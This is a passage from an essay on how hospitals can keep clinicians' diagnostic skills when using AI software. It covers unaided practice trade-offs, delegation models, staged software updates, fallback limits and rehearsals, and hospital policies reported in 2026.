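The invented clinic from the beginning shows how to weigh the risk of unaided practice against its benefit. In year 5 its software is wrong in 1% of cases. A dermatologist who has kept her skill gets about 0.9% of cases wrong with the software and 8% wrong alone, so each case she handles unaided is about 7 percentage points more likely to end in an error. Suppose that with practice she catches 60% of the software's errors instead of 30%, and gets 8% of cases wrong when working alone instead of 15%. This prevents errors in about 0.3% of cases while the software is running and in 0.07% through better work during outages.

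Practice on real patients therefore causes as many errors as it prevents when the clinician handles about 5% of cases without the software. Above that share, it causes more. If the clinic also expects one month every five years in which the software's error rate jumps to 20%, the break-even share rises to about 6%. Nobody has shown that handling 5% of cases unaided is enough to keep her skill at that level. If she needs to handle 20%, practising on patients is the wrong way to preserve her skill.

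The risk to patients from unaided practice also depends on who is practising, and it is highest with trainees, who need the practice most. Based on figures from the Norwegian colonoscopy study, inexperienced endoscopists would miss larger polyps in about eight more patients per 100 examinations without AI than with it. Experienced endoscopists did no better with AI than without it, so their unaided work did patients no measurable harm.

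Hospitals can also provide practice through simulation, which spares patients the risk but requires the hospital to pay for staff time. However, staff know that nobody will be harmed, and a set of images can't reproduce handling a colonoscope in a living patient. Rotating staff through a unit without AI gives them longer and more realistic practice. It also means that some people on every shift can work unaided, and it counteracts the split into skilled and unskilled groups that Frigerio and colleagues predict. Patients in that unit still go without the benefits of AI, so a hospital should place the unit where AI helps least and tell those patients that it isn't being used.

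When the task allows it, having doctors decide first avoids most of the conflict between giving them practice and giving patients the software's help. A dermatologist, for example, diagnoses a mole unaided and then sees the software's answer. This takes more time, and it is unclear whether it preserves skill. In Gajos and Mamykina's short experiment, people who chose first and then saw the AI's recommendation with its reasons learned nothing lasting. However, they were acquiring a skill, and experts may need less to maintain one.

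### Changing reliance more slowly

Premise 4 would be more likely to hold if people increased their reliance no faster than they could notice its effects. Huang and Vishnoi examine several ways to achieve this in their model of skill and delegation. The table shows the largest share of cases that a person can delegate at the start and still end up with high skill. The figures come from solving their equations for an AI with a skill of 0.5 and their usual settings.

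| How reliance changes | Person with skill 0.4 | Person with skill 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual speed | 24% | 43% |
| All changes a third as fast | 29% | 38% |
| Reductions twice as fast | 24% | 48% |

Slowing every change in how much a person relies on the AI helps someone less skilled than the AI, because she has more time to learn before she hands over too much. But it harms someone more skilled, because she takes longer to cut back on advice that is worse than her own judgement. A sensible rule would therefore let reliance grow slowly but fall quickly after evidence that the AI's advice is poor.

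Making delegation slightly less attractive also works in the model. An AI with a skill of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.04. If friction or a rule adds 0.21 to the loss people perceive, the AI becomes only as attractive as one with a skill of 0.5. The share that someone with a skill of 0.4 can safely delegate at the start then rises from about 2% to 24%. Huang and Vishnoi also model penalties for AI-generated work that a teacher detects. Those penalties may suit a school, but a hospital that punished doctors for following good advice would harm patients.

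This evidence is purely theoretical. A clinic might start by using new software for one case in ten and raise that share only while test scores hold up. It could monitor reliance through its ordinary records. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists over twelve years. They agreed with the AI in 97% of cases where it found no clot and 84% where it found one. These figures measure agreement but not whether it was justified. The clinic's rule for expanding use is failing if agreement keeps rising while staff catch a smaller share of planted errors.

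### Staged updates

For premise 5 to hold, a hospital needs to know what an update changes before its doctors rely on it. It can run the new version silently beside the old one and compare their answers. If they disagree on 3% of 10,000 cases, experts need to review only those 300 to find which kinds of case the new version handles worse. The vendor can then release the new version to a few doctors with a list of its new weaknesses, and keep the old version ready.

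Software companies commonly release updates with a list of changes. The experiments by Bansal and colleagues support checking updates for new errors, but they don't show whether experts heed such a list. The FDA's final guidance, in place since 2024, lets makers of AI medical devices get planned changes approved in advance if they describe the changes, the tests and the likely effects. The guidance deals more with the device itself than with the habits doctors have formed in using it.

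Monitoring has to continue after the release. In TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026*, Ashish Atreja, a former chief information officer at UC Davis Health, says that most organisations cannot monitor their models continuously. A staged release has failed if real errors turn up mainly among cases that doctors stopped checking because the old version handled them well.

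### A rehearsed fallback and a limit

A fallback needs a limit at which people stop using the software, measurements to check against that limit, and someone with the authority to act. The team should recalculate the limit on the software's error rate each time it measures the share of errors that people catch. In the invented clinic, the software error rate that the team could tolerate fell by almost half in five years because the dermatologist caught fewer errors.

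Running the software every night on a fixed set of archived cases would reveal a faulty update before the clinic opened. Because those cases stay the same, the test would miss problems caused by a new camera or a new mix of patients. Only planted errors and confirmed outcomes from current work can reveal those problems.

Other industries rehearse failures on live systems. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that randomly switches off the company's servers, so its engineers have to build services that keep working without them. A hospital would have to begin with simulations and quiet days, because a failure there can harm patients, while an interrupted film harms nobody. It should rehearse outages and also cases where the AI is running but wrong, since staff can easily miss a wrong output.

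The rehearsal should also last long enough to reveal a staff shortage. A breast screening programme may have enough staff for a day of double reading but not for a month. A fallback has failed if errors exceed the limit during the rehearsal, if managers keep postponing it, or if nobody stops the machine when the measurements cross the limit. I found no trial comparing hospitals with and without such rehearsals for AI.

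### What hospitals were doing in 2026

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that by October 2026 hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) describes one at Banner Health, which scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. This targets never-skilling, in which trainees never acquire a skill. Never-skilling is the easiest problem to safeguard against because a hospital can still decide what trainees must learn to do unaided.

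Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) cites a Black Book survey in which only 29% of hospitals had enforced policies that covered an inventory of their AI models, the models' origins and who had approved them. The other hospitals would struggle to run a staged update, which requires knowing which version is in use.

Some leaders had also stopped treating human review as sufficient. Patient Safety Learning (2026) quotes Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer at Penn Medicine, who said that "we humans are terrible at vigilance" and that there are not enough people for the job. Tanner reports that Eric Poon, his counterpart at Duke Health, asked which skills clinicians need to retain and told an audience that everybody is uncomfortable when the AI is absent.

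The American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society gave a partial answer that August in a framework for physicians. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports that the framework makes physicians responsible for defining which tasks they must keep, but doesn't aim to preserve every task they perform today.

The same article reports a viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA that rejects the whole effort, arguing that AI alone will probably provide better care in cognitive tasks than physicians with or without AI. It expects the gap to widen, partly because AI erodes physicians' skills. Its authors include the head of an AI health company and a venture capitalist. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone did score at least as well as the doctors who used it.

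But the loss of skill is partly a result of how hospitals organise the work, and the argument treats it as fixed. Even a hospital that accepted the argument would still have to check each update, measure the machine's errors and know when to stop using the machine. It could drop only the safeguards that preserve doctors' ability to do a task, and only if the task has a fallback that works without that ability.
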